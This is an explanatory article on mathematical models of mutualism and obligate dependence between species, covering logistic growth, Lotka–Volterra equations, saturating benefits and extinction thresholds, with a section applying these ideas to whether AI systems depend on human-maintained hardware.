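# Mutualism, parasitism and obligate dependence in models of interacting populations

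## How population models describe dependence between species

Mutualism is an interaction between two species, such as bees and flowers, in which each does better when the other is present. In *Ecological theory of mutualism*, a review of some ninety years of models, Hale and Valdovinos (2021) list the main types as seed dispersal, pollination, protection and the exchange of resources, and say that nearly every species on Earth takes part in at least one. In parasitism, one species gains and the other loses. Either kind of interaction can leave a species unable to live without its partner. Ecologists describe this dependence with equations for how fast a population grows alone and how much its partner changes that rate.

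Similar equations have recently appeared in work on artificial intelligence. AI systems depend on hardware that people build, power and repair, and several authors ask whether this dependence will keep the relationship good for people or will last only until machines can do the work. The biology comes first here because the arguments about machines borrow its terms and sometimes change their meaning.

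### One population on its own

The basic quantity is the per-capita growth rate, which is births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. If 100 birds rear 60 young in a year while 40 birds die, the rate is 0.2 per year. A population grows when its rate is above zero.

Crowding pulls the rate down. In the song sparrow counts from 1966 to 2003 that serve as the example in the textbook chapter *Density-dependent growth*, the population tended to grow after years with few birds and to shrink after years with many. Ecologists call this fall in the per-capita rate, as a population's own numbers rise, self-limitation. They need not know its cause (nest sites, seeds, insects) to put it in an equation. The simplest choice is a straight-line fall:

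$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,(r - sN)$$

Here $N$ is the number of individuals and $dN/dt$ is its rate of change. The term in brackets is the per-capita growth rate. It equals $r$ when the population is too sparse for crowding to matter, and each additional individual lowers it by $s$. This is the logistic equation, which Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in 1838, according to the course text *Populations & Ecosystems*.

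If $r = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, a population of 50 has a per-capita growth rate of 0.5 and gains 25 individuals per unit of time. At 110, the rate is −0.1 and the population loses 11. Births and deaths balance at $r/s = 100$, which is the carrying capacity, $K$. Any number at which a population stops changing is an equilibrium. Zero is also an equilibrium, because a population with no individuals has no births.

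An equilibrium is locally stable if the population returns to it after a small push, which is true of the carrying capacity but not of zero. The textbook chapter compares the carrying capacity to the bottom of a wok, to which a jostled marble rolls back, and zero to the rim, from which it rolls away. The slope of $dN/dt$ is $r - 2sN$, which equals $-r$ at the carrying capacity, so a small displacement $x_0$ shrinks over time as $x_0e^{-rt}$. With $r = 1$, a shortfall of ten birds shrinks to 3.7 after one unit of time. At zero the slope is $+r$, so a handful of colonists multiplies. This test applies only to small pushes.

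Models of this kind usually leave out migration and the effects of age, and treat encounters as random.

### Adding a partner

Let the population be a shrub, and let there be $P$ bees in reach of it. If each bee adds an amount $\beta$ to the shrub's per-capita growth rate, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,(r - sN + \beta P)$$

A constant $\beta$ is a simplification, since real benefits level off as partners become numerous, but it is good enough for definitions. With $r = 0.5$, $s = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the shrub population stops changing at 50 plants without bees and at 150 with 100 bees. Hale and Valdovinos usefully reserve the term "carrying capacity" for the population size without the partner, which here is 50.

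On a graph with shrub numbers on the horizontal axis and bee numbers on the vertical axis, the shrub's nullcline is the line along which the shrub population doesn't change. The shrub population increases to the left of the line and declines to the right. The bees have their own equation and nullcline. Where the two nullclines cross, neither population changes, so the pair is at equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if both populations return to it after a small disturbance to either or both.

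The signs of $\beta$ for the two species classify their interaction. It is mutualism if both are positive, competition if both are negative, and parasitism or predation if one is positive and the other negative. If one is positive and the other is zero, it is commensalism.

These signs can change with a pair's circumstances. *Density-Dependent Benefits in Ant-Hemipteran Mutualism* (2015) measured how fast colonies of a mealybug, a sap-sucking insect, grew with and without the ants that tend it. Growth slowed in both cases as the mealybugs became more crowded, but almost five times as steeply with ants. Tended colonies grew faster than untended ones on sparsely infested plants but more slowly above roughly 150 mealybugs per plant, so the ants' effect changed from positive to negative. The exact density at which this happens is uncertain, because the straight line for the untended colonies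 accounts for only 38% of the variation.

An ant species can also be a partner to one aphid species and a predator of another on the same plant. Mehrparvar, Zytynska and colleagues (2017), in *Coexistence through mutualist‐dependent reversal of competitive hierarchies*, studied three aphid species that live on tansy, only one of which ants tend. They put two adults of an untended species on each plant in a greenhouse. Both adults almost always survived to the second day without ants, but an average of fewer than one survived when ants were present. The researchers often saw worker ants carrying the aphids back to the nest.

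"Doing better" can be defined in more than one way. Hale and Valdovinos call coexistence mutualistic if both species reach higher numbers than they would alone, or if adding a few individuals of one species at equilibrium lets the other grow. One condition can hold without the other. For example, a tree may be much better off with ants than without them and still gain nothing from the thousandth ant. For questions about dependence, the relevant comparison is with the partner's complete absence.

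### Facultative and obligate partners

A species is facultative if it can persist without its partner, though worse off. It is obligate if it cannot, because deaths exceed births when the partner is absent. In the equation, this depends only on $r$, the per-capita growth rate without partners or crowding, and not on $\beta$, the size of the benefit. The species is facultative if $r$ is positive and obligate if $r$ is zero or negative. Hale and Valdovinos credit John Vandermeer and Douglas Boucher with what they call the groundbreaking idea that strength of interaction and degree of dependence are separate scales.

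An example with invented numbers shows the separation. An orchid grows next to the shrub, with the same self-limitation ($s = 0.01$) and the same 100 bees within reach.

| | $r$ | $\beta$ | What 100 bees add to the per-capita rate | Numbers without bees | Numbers with 100 bees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrub | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 50 | 150 |
| Orchid | −0.1 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

The shrub gains five times as much from the bees as the orchid does, but only the orchid dies out without them. The orchid population can grow only when there are more than 50 bees, and this kind of requirement produces the thresholds in obligate partnerships. The orchid's carrying capacity, $r/s$, is −10. A population can't be negative, but Vandermeer and Boucher interpreted a negative carrying capacity as the deficit that the partner must make up before the population can persist.

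Textbooks often write logistic growth as $rN(1 - N/K)$ and put the partner's benefit inside the same bracket. Making $r$ negative to represent an obligate species, as the textbook chapter *Mutualisms* suggests, then reverses every other sign too, so crowding speeds growth and the partner slows it. Keeping $r$, $s$ and $\beta$ as separate terms avoids the problem.

Yuccas and yucca moths are a standard example of an obligate pair. The moth uses mouthparts found in no other pollinators to push pollen down into the yucca's flower, where other insects would rarely deposit it (Agarwal and Althoff 2024, *Extreme specificity in obligate mutualism*). The flower offers no nectar to attract other pollinators. The moth lays its eggs in the flower's ovary, and the larvae eat some of the resulting seeds. According to *Comparative Phylogeography of a Coevolved Community*, 20 of the 27 yucca species with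 known pollinators each rely on a single moth species.

Even this pair doesn't fit the definition exactly. The yucca needs the moth to produce seed, but it also spreads by cloning itself, and *Presence of fruits decreases probability of retaining flowers* describes clumps that expand and persist for years this way. A yucca population that lost its moths would produce no new seedlings but would still look healthy for a long time.

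Most mutualisms are facultative, as Agarwal and Althoff point out, and the usual example is ants and aphids. The ants drive off ladybirds and other enemies, and the aphids feed the ants honeydew, a sugary liquid. John Addicott's model of the partnership, one of those in Hale and Valdovinos's review, covers only partners that can live alone, which some aphids cannot do. Mehrparvar and colleagues class the ant-tended aphid species on tansy as an obligate partner of ants, citing earlier work in which it survived and reproduced less well without them. These aphids should need ants less where there are fewer predators. A species' intrinsic growth rate, $r$, therefore applies to a given place, because it includes the effects of everything there except the partner, such as enemies, food and weather.

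The sign of $r$ settles whether a population eventually disappears without its partner. How far below zero it lies settles how quickly.

Dependence can also be one-sided. Agarwal and Althoff count a mutualism as obligate even if only one partner requires the other. "Obligate" means only that a species cannot live without its partner, so the term applies as much to a tapeworm, which harms its host, as to a yucca moth.

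### Carrying the terms over to machines

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, drew that inference about machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, he predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He supposed that the machines would "treat us kindly", because they would need people to feed them, mend them and produce their young. But that need would only give machines a reason to keep some people alive and working, not to treat them kindly. Butler was also inconsistent about how long the need would last. He wrote that reproduction would always remain in human hands, then a few lines later that machines may yet develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans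 and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests Butler's conjecture in a formal model and finds that it holds only under certain conditions.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider began *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) with the fig tree and its wasp. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. The analogy fits people and computers only loosely. Licklider argued that the partnership would think much more effectively than people can alone, which would be a large benefit but not one people need to survive, so the relationship is facultative for them. He also didn't expect it to be permanent. He thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions in due course, and guessed that there would be some 15 years in which to use the symbiosis, adding that the figure "may be 10 or 500".

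Applying population models to AI as more than an analogy requires deciding what to count. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, counts every AI system running at a given moment, including each copy or variant of the same model. Lo and Zhao use a more uniform unit, the AI "instance", which is a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A large model therefore comprises many instances, and population size measures computing capacity. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between a few months and a year, and 25 to 120 of these fit into a human generation. An instance's offspring are the instances that carry over into the next cycle. Systems do not need to want to reproduce, because people and firms do the copying, and systems whose behaviour attracts more copying become more common.

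The two ways of counting can give different results. If engineers halve the computing that a model needs, a data centre can run twice as many copies with the same capacity. For questions about dependence, capacity seems the better unit, because copying software is quick and cheap, whereas chips and electricity are scarce and people have to supply them. Growth is then the rate at which new capacity enters service, minus the rate at which existing capacity breaks down or its owners switch it off. Competition for limited chips and power acts as self-limitation.

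On this reading, AI systems are obligate if their running capacity would shrink to nothing without human work. AI could not have come into existence without people, but that is irrelevant to whether it could continue without them. Mohseni likewise sets AI's origin aside and takes as its baseline what it could produce without people's contribution. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all capacity failed each year and nobody replaced it. Then $r$ would be −0.1, and half the capacity would be gone in about seven years. Capacity would run out much sooner if the power supply failed first, but AI would be obligate in either case.

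Mohseni's measure of independence runs from 0 to 1 and gives the fraction of full productivity that AI retains without human support. It differs from $r$. Whether AI systems that retained 30% of their productivity could replace their worn-out machines would depend on how much of that output the replacements required.

People lived without AI until very recently, so Lo and Zhao give the human population in their model a positive growth rate of its own, which makes people the facultative partner. They measure AI's effect on people by population growth, while Mohseni measures it by payoff, meaning how well off people are compared with the time before AI. These measures can disagree. Livestock, for example, are very numerous because people find them useful, but few people would want to live as they do.

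## Mutual benefit in equations: why the linear model runs away and saturation stops it

The shrub's equation treated the number of bees as fixed. In nature, bees also multiply when there are more shrubs to feed on, and the extra bees then raise the shrub's growth again. A model of mutualism therefore needs an equation for each population:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = N_1\,(r_1 - a_{11}N_1 + a_{12}N_2)$$

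$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = N_2\,(r_2 - a_{22}N_2 + a_{21}N_1)$$

As before, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the per-capita growth rates without partners or crowding. The self-limitation $s$ becomes $a_{11}$ for species 1 and $a_{22}$ for species 2. The benefit $\beta$ becomes $a_{12}$, the amount each individual of species 2 adds to the growth rate of species 1, and $a_{21}$, the benefit in the other direction.

This is the Lotka–Volterra model of mutualism. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote the original equations for predators and competitors. In 1935, G. F. Gause and A. A. Witt changed the sign of the competition terms from minus to plus to describe what they called mutual aid. Their version used carrying capacities, so it covered only facultative partners. The form above, which Vandermeer and Boucher used in 1978, also allows $r$ to be negative.

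### When two facultative partners settle down

Species 1 stops changing when $N_1 = (r_1 + a_{12}N_2)/a_{11}$, and species 2 has a matching condition. Solving the two together gives

$$N_1^* = \frac{r_1a_{22} + r_2a_{12}}{a_{11}a_{22} - a_{12}a_{21}}$$

and the mirror image for species 2. If both partners are facultative, the top of the fraction is positive, so the equilibrium exists only if

$$a_{12}a_{21} < a_{11}a_{22}$$

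The same inequality makes the equilibrium stable. Each extra individual of species 1 makes room for $a_{21}/a_{22}$ more individuals of species 2, and each of those makes room for $a_{12}/a_{11}$ more of species 1. The product of the two ratios is therefore the number of further individuals of species 1 that one extra individual makes room for. If one extra shrub leads to enough extra bees to support another half a shrub, the effect fades with each round, but if those bees support more than one extra shrub, it grows.

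Suppose both species have $r = 1$ and self-limitation of 1, with numbers counted in thousands, and each gives the other the same benefit $b$. Alone, each population would settle at 1. Together, each settles at $1/(1-b)$, which is the sum of the series $1 + b + b^2 + \dots$. A benefit of 0.5 gives an equilibrium of 2, a benefit of 0.9 gives 10, and a benefit of 0.99 gives 100. At $b = 1$ the benefit cancels the crowding, leaving $dN/dt = N$, and both populations grow exponentially. When $b$ is above 1, growth is faster than exponential. With $b = 1.5$, two populations that both start at 1 become infinite after 1.1 units of time.

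There is little warning as $b$ approaches this limit. If both populations are below equilibrium by the same small amount, the shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1 per unit of time whether $b$ is 0.5 or 0.99.

Stability depends only on the product of the two benefits, so a lopsided partnership can be stable even if one species gains a great deal. If species 1 receives a benefit of 4 and returns only 0.2, the product is 0.8 and the populations settle at 25 and 6.

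### Is unlimited growth a failure of the model?

According to Hale and Valdovinos, Gause and Witt themselves remarked that infinite populations were obviously unreasonable and that experiments in microcosms suggested the interaction should weaken as the populations grew. Most ecologists today give a similar answer, but after Gause and Witt's work, theoretical work on mutualism stopped for nearly forty years.

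Boucher, James and Keeler (1982), in *The Ecology of Mutualism*, note that ecologists also almost entirely ignored the earlier mathematical work of Vladimir Kostitzin, a Russian revolutionary who had headed the Soviet Union's Geophysics Institute before moving to France. They suggest, only as a hypothesis for historians, that ecologists avoided mutualism because of its association with left-wing politics, especially the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, whose *Mutual Aid* appeared in 1902.

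When theorists returned to mutualism in the 1970s, the ecologist Robert May called unlimited growth a "silly solution". He had also found that mutualism tended to destabilise model communities with many species. If communities needed stability to survive, mutualism should therefore be rare, but it isn't.

Vandermeer and Boucher disputed the premise, arguing that ecologists want to know whether species persist, and that a population growing toward infinity does persist. Whether it would return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance is, in their view, a different and less useful question. Boucher and his co-authors put this more strongly in 1982, calling the usual stability criteria "probably irrelevant to existence in the real world".

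Rohr, Bersier and Arditi (2025), in *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, revive the argument with a single population. A conservationist is pleased to find that an endangered species has a positive growth rate. The simplest growth equation then sends its numbers to infinity, but everyone understands that some limit will eventually apply. They extended this reasoning to random communities of 10 to several hundred species, with every kind of interaction, and simulated 1,000 communities of each size, nudging each one away from equilibrium. Communities with fewer than about 50 species always returned to equilibrium, while sufficiently large ones never did. In the large communities, some species disappeared and at least one grew without limit.

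They then multiplied each species' growth by $(N_{max} - N)/N_{max}$, which slows growth to zero as the population approaches the ceiling $N_{max}$. Every community stabilized, and the larger ones ended with more surviving species. In our example, this ceiling would turn the runaway growth at $b = 1.5$ into a stable state with both populations at $N_{max}$.

Vandermeer and Boucher seem right about survival. The linear model is a reasonable guide to whether two sparse populations will increase, but not to how many individuals there will eventually be or how much of that number is due to the partner. Adding a ceiling doesn't help, because the modeller chooses its value. Rohr and colleagues, for example, set theirs at 1,000 for every species. To predict the final numbers and the partner's contribution, the equations need to include whatever actually stops the growth.

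### Benefits that level off

The usual remedy is a saturating benefit, one that levels off as partners become more numerous. Let $N$ and $M$ be the two populations, again with $r = 1$ and self-limitation of 1:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left(1 + \frac{2M}{1+M} - N\right)$$

The equation for $M$ is the same with the letters exchanged. When partners are scarce, the benefit is close to $2M$, twice the strength at which the linear model runs away. But the benefit never exceeds 2, however many partners there are.

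| Partners, $M$ | Linear benefit, $2M$ | Saturating benefit, $2M/(1+M)$ | Gain per additional partner when saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.41 | 4.83 | 1.41 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.82 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.98 | 0.0002 |

At equilibrium the two populations are equal, so $N = 1 + 2N/(1+N)$. This simplifies to $N^2 - 2N - 1 = 0$, whose positive solution is $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41. If both populations are at 2, their per-capita growth rate is 0.33 and they increase, while at 3 it is −0.5 and they decline. Near equilibrium, a small increase in one population raises the level at which the other stops growing by only 0.17 times as much. The feedback through both species is therefore $0.17 \times 0.17$, or about 0.03, so disturbances fade quickly.

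A stronger benefit raises the equilibrium but doesn't remove it. If the maximum benefit is 20 instead of 2, the populations settle at about 20. Hale and Valdovinos found throughout the models they reviewed that two facultative partners with saturating benefits coexist stably, however strong the interaction is.

The populations stay bounded even if only one partner's benefit saturates. Suppose $N$ gains $2M$ without limit while $M$ gains only $2N/(1+N)$. Then $M$ cannot settle above 3, which keeps $N$ below 7, and the populations settle at $N \approx 6.46$ and $M \approx 2.73$.

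Saturation explains how a tree can be much better off with ants and still gain nothing from the thousandth ant. In the symmetrical example, holding $M$ at half its equilibrium number would lower $N$ by only 13%, but removing $M$ altogether would lower it by 59%.

These pairs do not cycle as predators and prey often do. Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions in a Mutualistic Context*, prove that lasting cycles cannot occur in a broad class of two-species models if each species always helps the other. Once both populations are rising, neither can be the first to decline, because its partner's continuing growth pushes its own growth rate back up. Cycles become possible only if the interaction is harmful at some population sizes.

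### What makes benefits saturate

The simplest cause is time. Suppose a searching bee finds flowers at a rate $a$ for each flower within reach and then spends a time $h$ handling each one. If it makes $V$ visits per unit of time, it is busy for a fraction $hV$ of its time and searches for the rest. Its visiting rate with $F$ flowers in reach is therefore $V = aF(1 - hV)$, which rearranges to

$$V = \frac{aF}{1 + ahF}$$

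With $a = 0.01$ per second and $h = 5$ seconds, the bee visits 6 flowers a minute when 20 are within reach and 10.9 when there are 200. It can never visit more than 12 a minute, because at that rate it would spend all its time handling flowers. Ecologists had already used this curve for predators, which need time to eat their prey, when David Wright put it into a model of mutualism in 1989. He added it to each partner's growth rate and kept a separate term for self-limitation. The worked example above is Wright's model with convenient numbers.

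Robert Whittaker had modelled saturation differently in the 1970s, for a host and its symbiont, a species that lives in close association with it. In his model, the benefit from a given number of symbionts levels off as *hosts* become more numerous, because of unspecified environmental limits. Antony Dean's *A simple model of mutualism* (1983) also assumes general limits to what a population can gain. Dean concluded that two facultative partners would reach a stable equilibrium from any starting numbers, though thresholds could appear if one partner were obligate. Hale and Valdovinos suspect that the lack of biological detail in such models led ecologists to abandon an otherwise fruitful approach.

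Several things limit how much plants gain from pollinators. A fixed number of bees can make only so many visits, so each plant receives fewer as plants multiply. A plant also has a limited number of ovules to fertilise, and there is limited ground in which its seeds can germinate. Jorge Soberón and Carlos Martinez del Rio built a model on the first of these limits, the pollinators' time. A bee's handling time can limit the benefit to both sides, because the bee gains little from additional flowers and the plants have to share its visits.

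Holland and DeAngelis (2010), in *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, tried to bring these cases together by treating mutualists as consumers of what their partners supply. A plant and a root fungus, for example, each consume something the other provides, sugars in one direction and phosphorus in the other. A bee consumes nectar, while the plant receives a service. The benefit in their equations is $c\,aM/(h+M)$, where $a$ is its maximum, $h$ is the number of partners that gives half the maximum, and $c$ converts food or services into growth. (Here $a$ and $h$ do not mean what they meant for the bee.)

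In one example, two facultative partners each have $r = 0.3$ and a self-limitation coefficient of 0.01, so each would reach 30 alone. The partnership adds up to 0.6 to each growth rate, and both populations settle at about 70. They would reach 90 if the model did not also subtract the growth each population loses by supplying its partner.

These models assume different limits on the benefit, which may level off with the number of partners, the number of recipients or both. In all of them, facultative pairs settle at a stable equilibrium, so ecologists don't need to know exactly why the benefit levels off to judge whether such a pair is stable.

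Models with saturating benefits still need self-limitation. Without the final $-N$ in the worked example, the per-capita growth rate would always lie between 1 and 3 and both populations would grow forever. Saturation only ensures that crowding eventually offsets the benefit. As Johnson and Amarasekare (2013) point out, the crowding in most models comes from competition within each species for background resources unrelated to the mutualism. The models therefore show that mutual benefit doesn't overwhelm an existing limit, but they don't explain the limit.

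Saturation can also fail to prevent runaway growth when the benefit is relief from crowding. Suppose partners provide living space, so that $M$ of them reduce self-limitation from 1 to $1 - 2M/(1+M)$. This benefit levels off, but self-limitation reaches zero at $M = 1$. Above that, each new individual *raises* the growth rate of its own population, which can then run away unless something else limits it. In Addicott's model of ants and aphids, by contrast, partners speed up growth without changing the final numbers, and the pair is always stable even though the benefit is linear.

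### Crowding that gets steeper

Runaway growth in the linear model depends on two straight lines, one for the benefit and one for crowding. Saturation bends the first. Moore, Catella and Abbott, whose work Hale and Valdovinos include in their review, left the benefit linear and bent the second:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,(r - sN^{\theta} + bM)$$

The exponent $\theta$ (theta) sets how self-limitation increases with population size. At $\theta = 1$, this is the Lotka–Volterra model. If $\theta$ is greater than 1, each additional individual lowers the growth rate by more than the one before.

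With $\theta = 2$ for both partners, $r = s = 1$ and a linear benefit of 2, the populations stop changing when $N^2 = 1 + 2N$. This happens to be the same equation as in the saturating example, so they again settle at 2.41. With a benefit of 10, they settle at about 10.1. However large $b$ is, $N^2$ exceeds $bN$ once $N$ is large enough, and the pair is always stable.

Decelerating self-limitation makes runaway growth easier to trigger. With $\theta = 0.5$, a benefit of more than 0.25 produces unlimited growth. At 0.2 there is a stable equilibrium at 1.91, but if a disturbance pushed both populations above 13.1, they would still grow without limit.

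This remedy therefore depends on the species. Hale and Valdovinos associate accelerating self-limitation with sedentary organisms such as flowering plants, and decelerating self-limitation with fast-breeding ones. A plant might stabilise its partnership with an insect, since only one partner's self-limitation needs to accelerate if the other's is linear. If the insect's self-limitation decelerates, the plant's must accelerate enough to compensate. For the pair to be stable at any strength of benefit, the product of their exponents must be greater than 1.

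The two examples settle at the same point but respond differently to abundant partners. If an experimenter held $M$ at 100, $N$ would rise to 2.98 with a saturating benefit and to 14.2 with accelerating self-limitation. Adding partners well beyond their natural numbers could therefore show which process is at work. Few studies provide such evidence. Hale and Valdovinos note that most studies measure what individuals gain, such as survival or seed production, rather than what happens to the population.

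Real populations may well have both kinds of curve. Saturation seems the more general explanation, because it works with any of these shapes of self-limitation and because there is a limit to how fast a bee can visit flowers.

### Deriving the coefficients from what organisms do

In all these models the ecologist chooses the shape of the curves. A more recent approach derives the Lotka–Volterra terms from the resources that organisms consume and release. Cropp and Norbury (2019) showed that accounting for resources explicitly is enough to give sensible results for obligate pairs, which otherwise die out or grow without limit.

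In *Emergent competition resolves the paradox of stable microbial mutualisms*, Meacock and Mitri simulated two strains of bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant inflow of nutrients and outflow of its contents. Each strain lacks one amino acid and gets it from the other, and both feed on the same carbon source.

A strain's per-capita growth rate, $g_i$, depends on the concentrations of these chemicals, so it changes only when they do. The concentrations change because of the flow through the vessel and because of what the cells consume and release. The rate of change of $g_i$ is therefore a sum of these effects:

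$$\frac{dg_i}{dt} = m_i + \sum_j c_{ij}N_j$$

The term $m_i$ is the effect of the flow, and $c_{ij}$ is the effect of each cell of strain $j$. At equilibrium the left side is zero, and the equation has the same form as the Lotka–Volterra equations at equilibrium, with $m_i$ in place of the intrinsic growth rate and $c_{ij}$ in place of the interaction coefficients.

Meacock and Mitri then increased the rate at which one strain produced its amino acid. The coefficients between the strains started positive but fell and became negative as production rose, although one would expect them to increase. The populations still grew larger, and the equilibrium was stable at every rate of production.

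This happens because the nutrient that limits growth changes. When amino acids are scarce, a strain grows faster if its partner supplies more, so each additional partner cell helps. When they are plentiful, carbon limits both strains instead, and an additional partner cell mainly uses up carbon. The coefficients then describe competition, even though the bacteria are exchanging more amino acids than before.

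This gives saturation a physical basis. A constant $a_{12}$ implies that the partner's contribution remains the limiting factor however abundant the partner becomes. In the chemostat, and probably in most real environments, something else eventually runs short. The shared food supply also produces the crowding that other models include as an assumption.

It also makes the signs of fitted coefficients harder to interpret. These coefficients describe the effect of small changes at one equilibrium, so they can't predict what would happen if the partner disappeared. An ecologist who estimated $a_{12}$ from a thriving culture might find it negative and wrongly conclude that the strains were only competitors. The sign of the term that stands in for $r$ doesn't show whether a strain can live alone, either. It was negative at low production and positive at high production, yet neither strain could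 ever live without the other's amino acid.

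## Obligate partners and the threshold below which both die out

Two obligate partners cannot recover from small numbers, because each declines whenever the other is rare. A pair that thrives in large numbers may therefore die out if it starts from small ones. Facultative partners can recover from small numbers because each can grow on its own.

The linear model shows part of this. If the symmetrical pair from before, with self-limitation of 1 and a benefit $b$ from each partner, has $r = -1$, the per-capita growth rate when both populations have size $N$ is $-1 + (b-1)N$. With $b = 0.5$, the rate is negative at every size and both populations die out. With $b = 1.5$, it is negative below $N = 2$, where both die out, and positive above, where both grow without limit. $N = 2$ is an equilibrium, but any disturbance that raises or lowers both populations sends them away from it.

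This follows from the general formula for $N_1^*$. If both growth rates are negative, so is the numerator, and the equilibrium is positive only if the denominator is negative too. That requires $a_{12}a_{21} > a_{11}a_{22}$, which is the condition for runaway growth. The linear model therefore has no stable positive equilibrium for two obligate partners. Vandermeer and Boucher described these outcomes in 1978. Graves, Peckham and Pastor (2006) point out in *A 2D Differential Equations Model for Mutualism* that the linear model can produce either stable coexistence or a threshold, but never both with the same coefficients.

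### A threshold with a stable state above it

Saturating benefits allow both. Let $N$ and $M$ be two obligate partners, counted in millions:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left(-0.1 + \frac{M}{1+M} - 0.1N\right)$$

The equation for $M$ is the same with the letters exchanged. If the populations are equal, they stop changing when $N^2 - 8N + 1 = 0$, which has solutions $4 - \sqrt{15} \approx 0.127$ and $4 + \sqrt{15} \approx 7.87$. If both start below 0.127 they die out, and if both start above it they settle at 7.87. Ecologists call this bistability because extinction and coexistence are both stable outcomes.

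The pair is fairly robust. If a disaster killed 98% of both populations at equilibrium, 0.157 million of each would remain and both would recover. If it killed 99%, both would die out. However, a few colonists of each species could not start the partnership in a new place.

Stronger benefits make the pair safer from extinction. The table shows the effect of changing the maximum benefit, which is 1 in the equation above.

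| Maximum benefit | Threshold | Stable size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | none (both always die out) |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 7.87 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 17.9 |

When the maximum benefit is 0.4, the threshold and the stable population size both equal 1. With any smaller maximum benefit, both populations die out whatever their starting numbers. Hale and Valdovinos found the same pattern across the models they reviewed. An obligate partner needs a strong interaction to persist, and strengthening the interaction lowers the threshold.

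### When the two populations are unequal

The threshold of 0.127 applies only when the two populations are equal. In general the boundary is a curve on the graph of $N$ against $M$, and a large population of one species can partly make up for a small population of the other. With 8 million of species $N$, both species recover if there are 1,000 of species $M$, but both die out if there are only 100. They die out even though their combined population is far larger than that of a pair that starts with 200,000 of each and survives.

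In the second case, species $M$ has abundant partners and little crowding, so at first it multiplies more than 300-fold. But species $N$ is crowded and receives almost no benefit, so it shrinks quickly. By the time there are tens of thousands of $M$, too few $N$ remain to support them, and $M$ declines as well.

Hale and Valdovinos point out that saving the more numerous species requires supplementing its rare partner, even though the rare population may appear to be recovering. An observer would probably supplement the wrong species. In the example, adding 900 individuals of $M$ at the start would rescue both species, while adding 900 of $N$ would make almost no difference.

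An obligate species that loses its partner completely dies out, however large its population. Without $M$, species $N$ would fall from its equilibrium of 7.87 to 1.2 after 5 units of time and to 0.5 after 10. The fall is fastest at the beginning, when crowding adds to the deaths.

### When only one partner is obligate

If one partner can live alone, there may be no threshold. Suppose $M$ stays as it is, but $N$ has a positive growth rate of 0.05. Without $M$, species $N$ settles at 0.5. At that level it adds 0.33 to the growth rate of $M$, which more than offsets the deficit of 0.1. Even a few individuals of $M$ can therefore increase, and the two species end up coexisting from any starting numbers.

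If the growth rate of $N$ is only 0.005, $N$ settles at 0.05 on its own and adds less than 0.05 to the growth rate of $M$. A small population of $M$ now dies out, leaving $N$ by itself. But if both species start in large numbers, they settle at about 8.9 and 8.0. The threshold exists because $N$, the facultative partner, is too sparse on its own to support $M$, the obligate one.

Graves and colleagues found the same range of outcomes in a model where the benefit levels off exponentially. In a third case, the obligate species always dies out. They suggest testing the model on lichens of the genus *Peltigera*, in which the fungus is obligate but the cyanobacteria that supply it with nitrogen can usually live on their own. Strains with different growth rates should fall on different sides of the model's boundaries.

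They also infer that pairs with one obligate partner may be common in nature and pairs with two may be rare, since two obligate partners can coexist only over a much smaller range of growth rates. This is weak evidence, because they drew the diagram for one choice of the other coefficients and natural selection does not set growth rates at random.

### Too few of one's own kind, or too few partners

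In the worked example, the per-capita growth rate is −0.06 when both populations are at 0.05, 0.30 when both are at 1, and 0.37 when both are at 2. Beyond that, crowding starts to lower it. An Allee effect is a per-capita growth rate that rises with a population's own numbers when those numbers are low. A weak Allee effect leaves the rate positive even in the smallest populations and so creates no threshold, whereas a strong one makes the rate negative there, so small populations die out.

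The cause in this example is a shortage of partners. When $N$ is rare, it cannot support many $M$, and the scarcity of $M$ then harms $N$. An individual of $N$ would do well, however rare its own species was, if there were enough $M$.

Some species also need company of their own kind. Hale, Maes and Valdovinos (2022), in *Simple Mechanisms of Plant Reproductive Benefits Yield Different Dynamics*, compared plants that need animals to carry their pollen with plants that need animals to carry their seeds. For $P$ plants and $A$ animals, the benefit to each plant is proportional to

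$$\frac{aAP}{1+ahP+aAP} \ \text{ for pollination,} \qquad \frac{aA}{1+ahP+aA} \ \text{ for seed dispersal,}$$

where $a$ is the rate at which an animal finds plants and $h$ is the time it spends on each. The extra $P$ in the formula for pollination reflects the fact that an animal must visit two plants of the same species to transfer pollen between them. A bird can disperse the seeds of a solitary tree, but a bee cannot cross-pollinate a solitary flower. When plants are sparse, the pollination benefit depends on the product $AP$, so a tenth as many plants need about ten times as many pollinators. Since the pollinators have limits of their own, a sufficiently sparse plant population declines.

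Conservation managers should add partners where partners are too few, but add plants where an obligate plant is too sparse to be pollinated. Hale and Valdovinos also distinguish a third threshold, which arises when too many partners exploit the species that feeds them.

Facultative plants, which can live without animals, can have a threshold too. In some versions of the pollination model, such a plant settles at either low or high numbers, depending on its starting numbers, and both species survive in either case.

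Field evidence for any of these thresholds is scarce. Hale and Valdovinos cite direct observations in fruit-eating animals and the plants they feed on, and in leafcutter ants and the fungus they farm, but note that the researchers who made these observations had not described them as thresholds. Microbes are easier to test because an experimenter can choose the starting numbers.

### An obligate pair made in the laboratory

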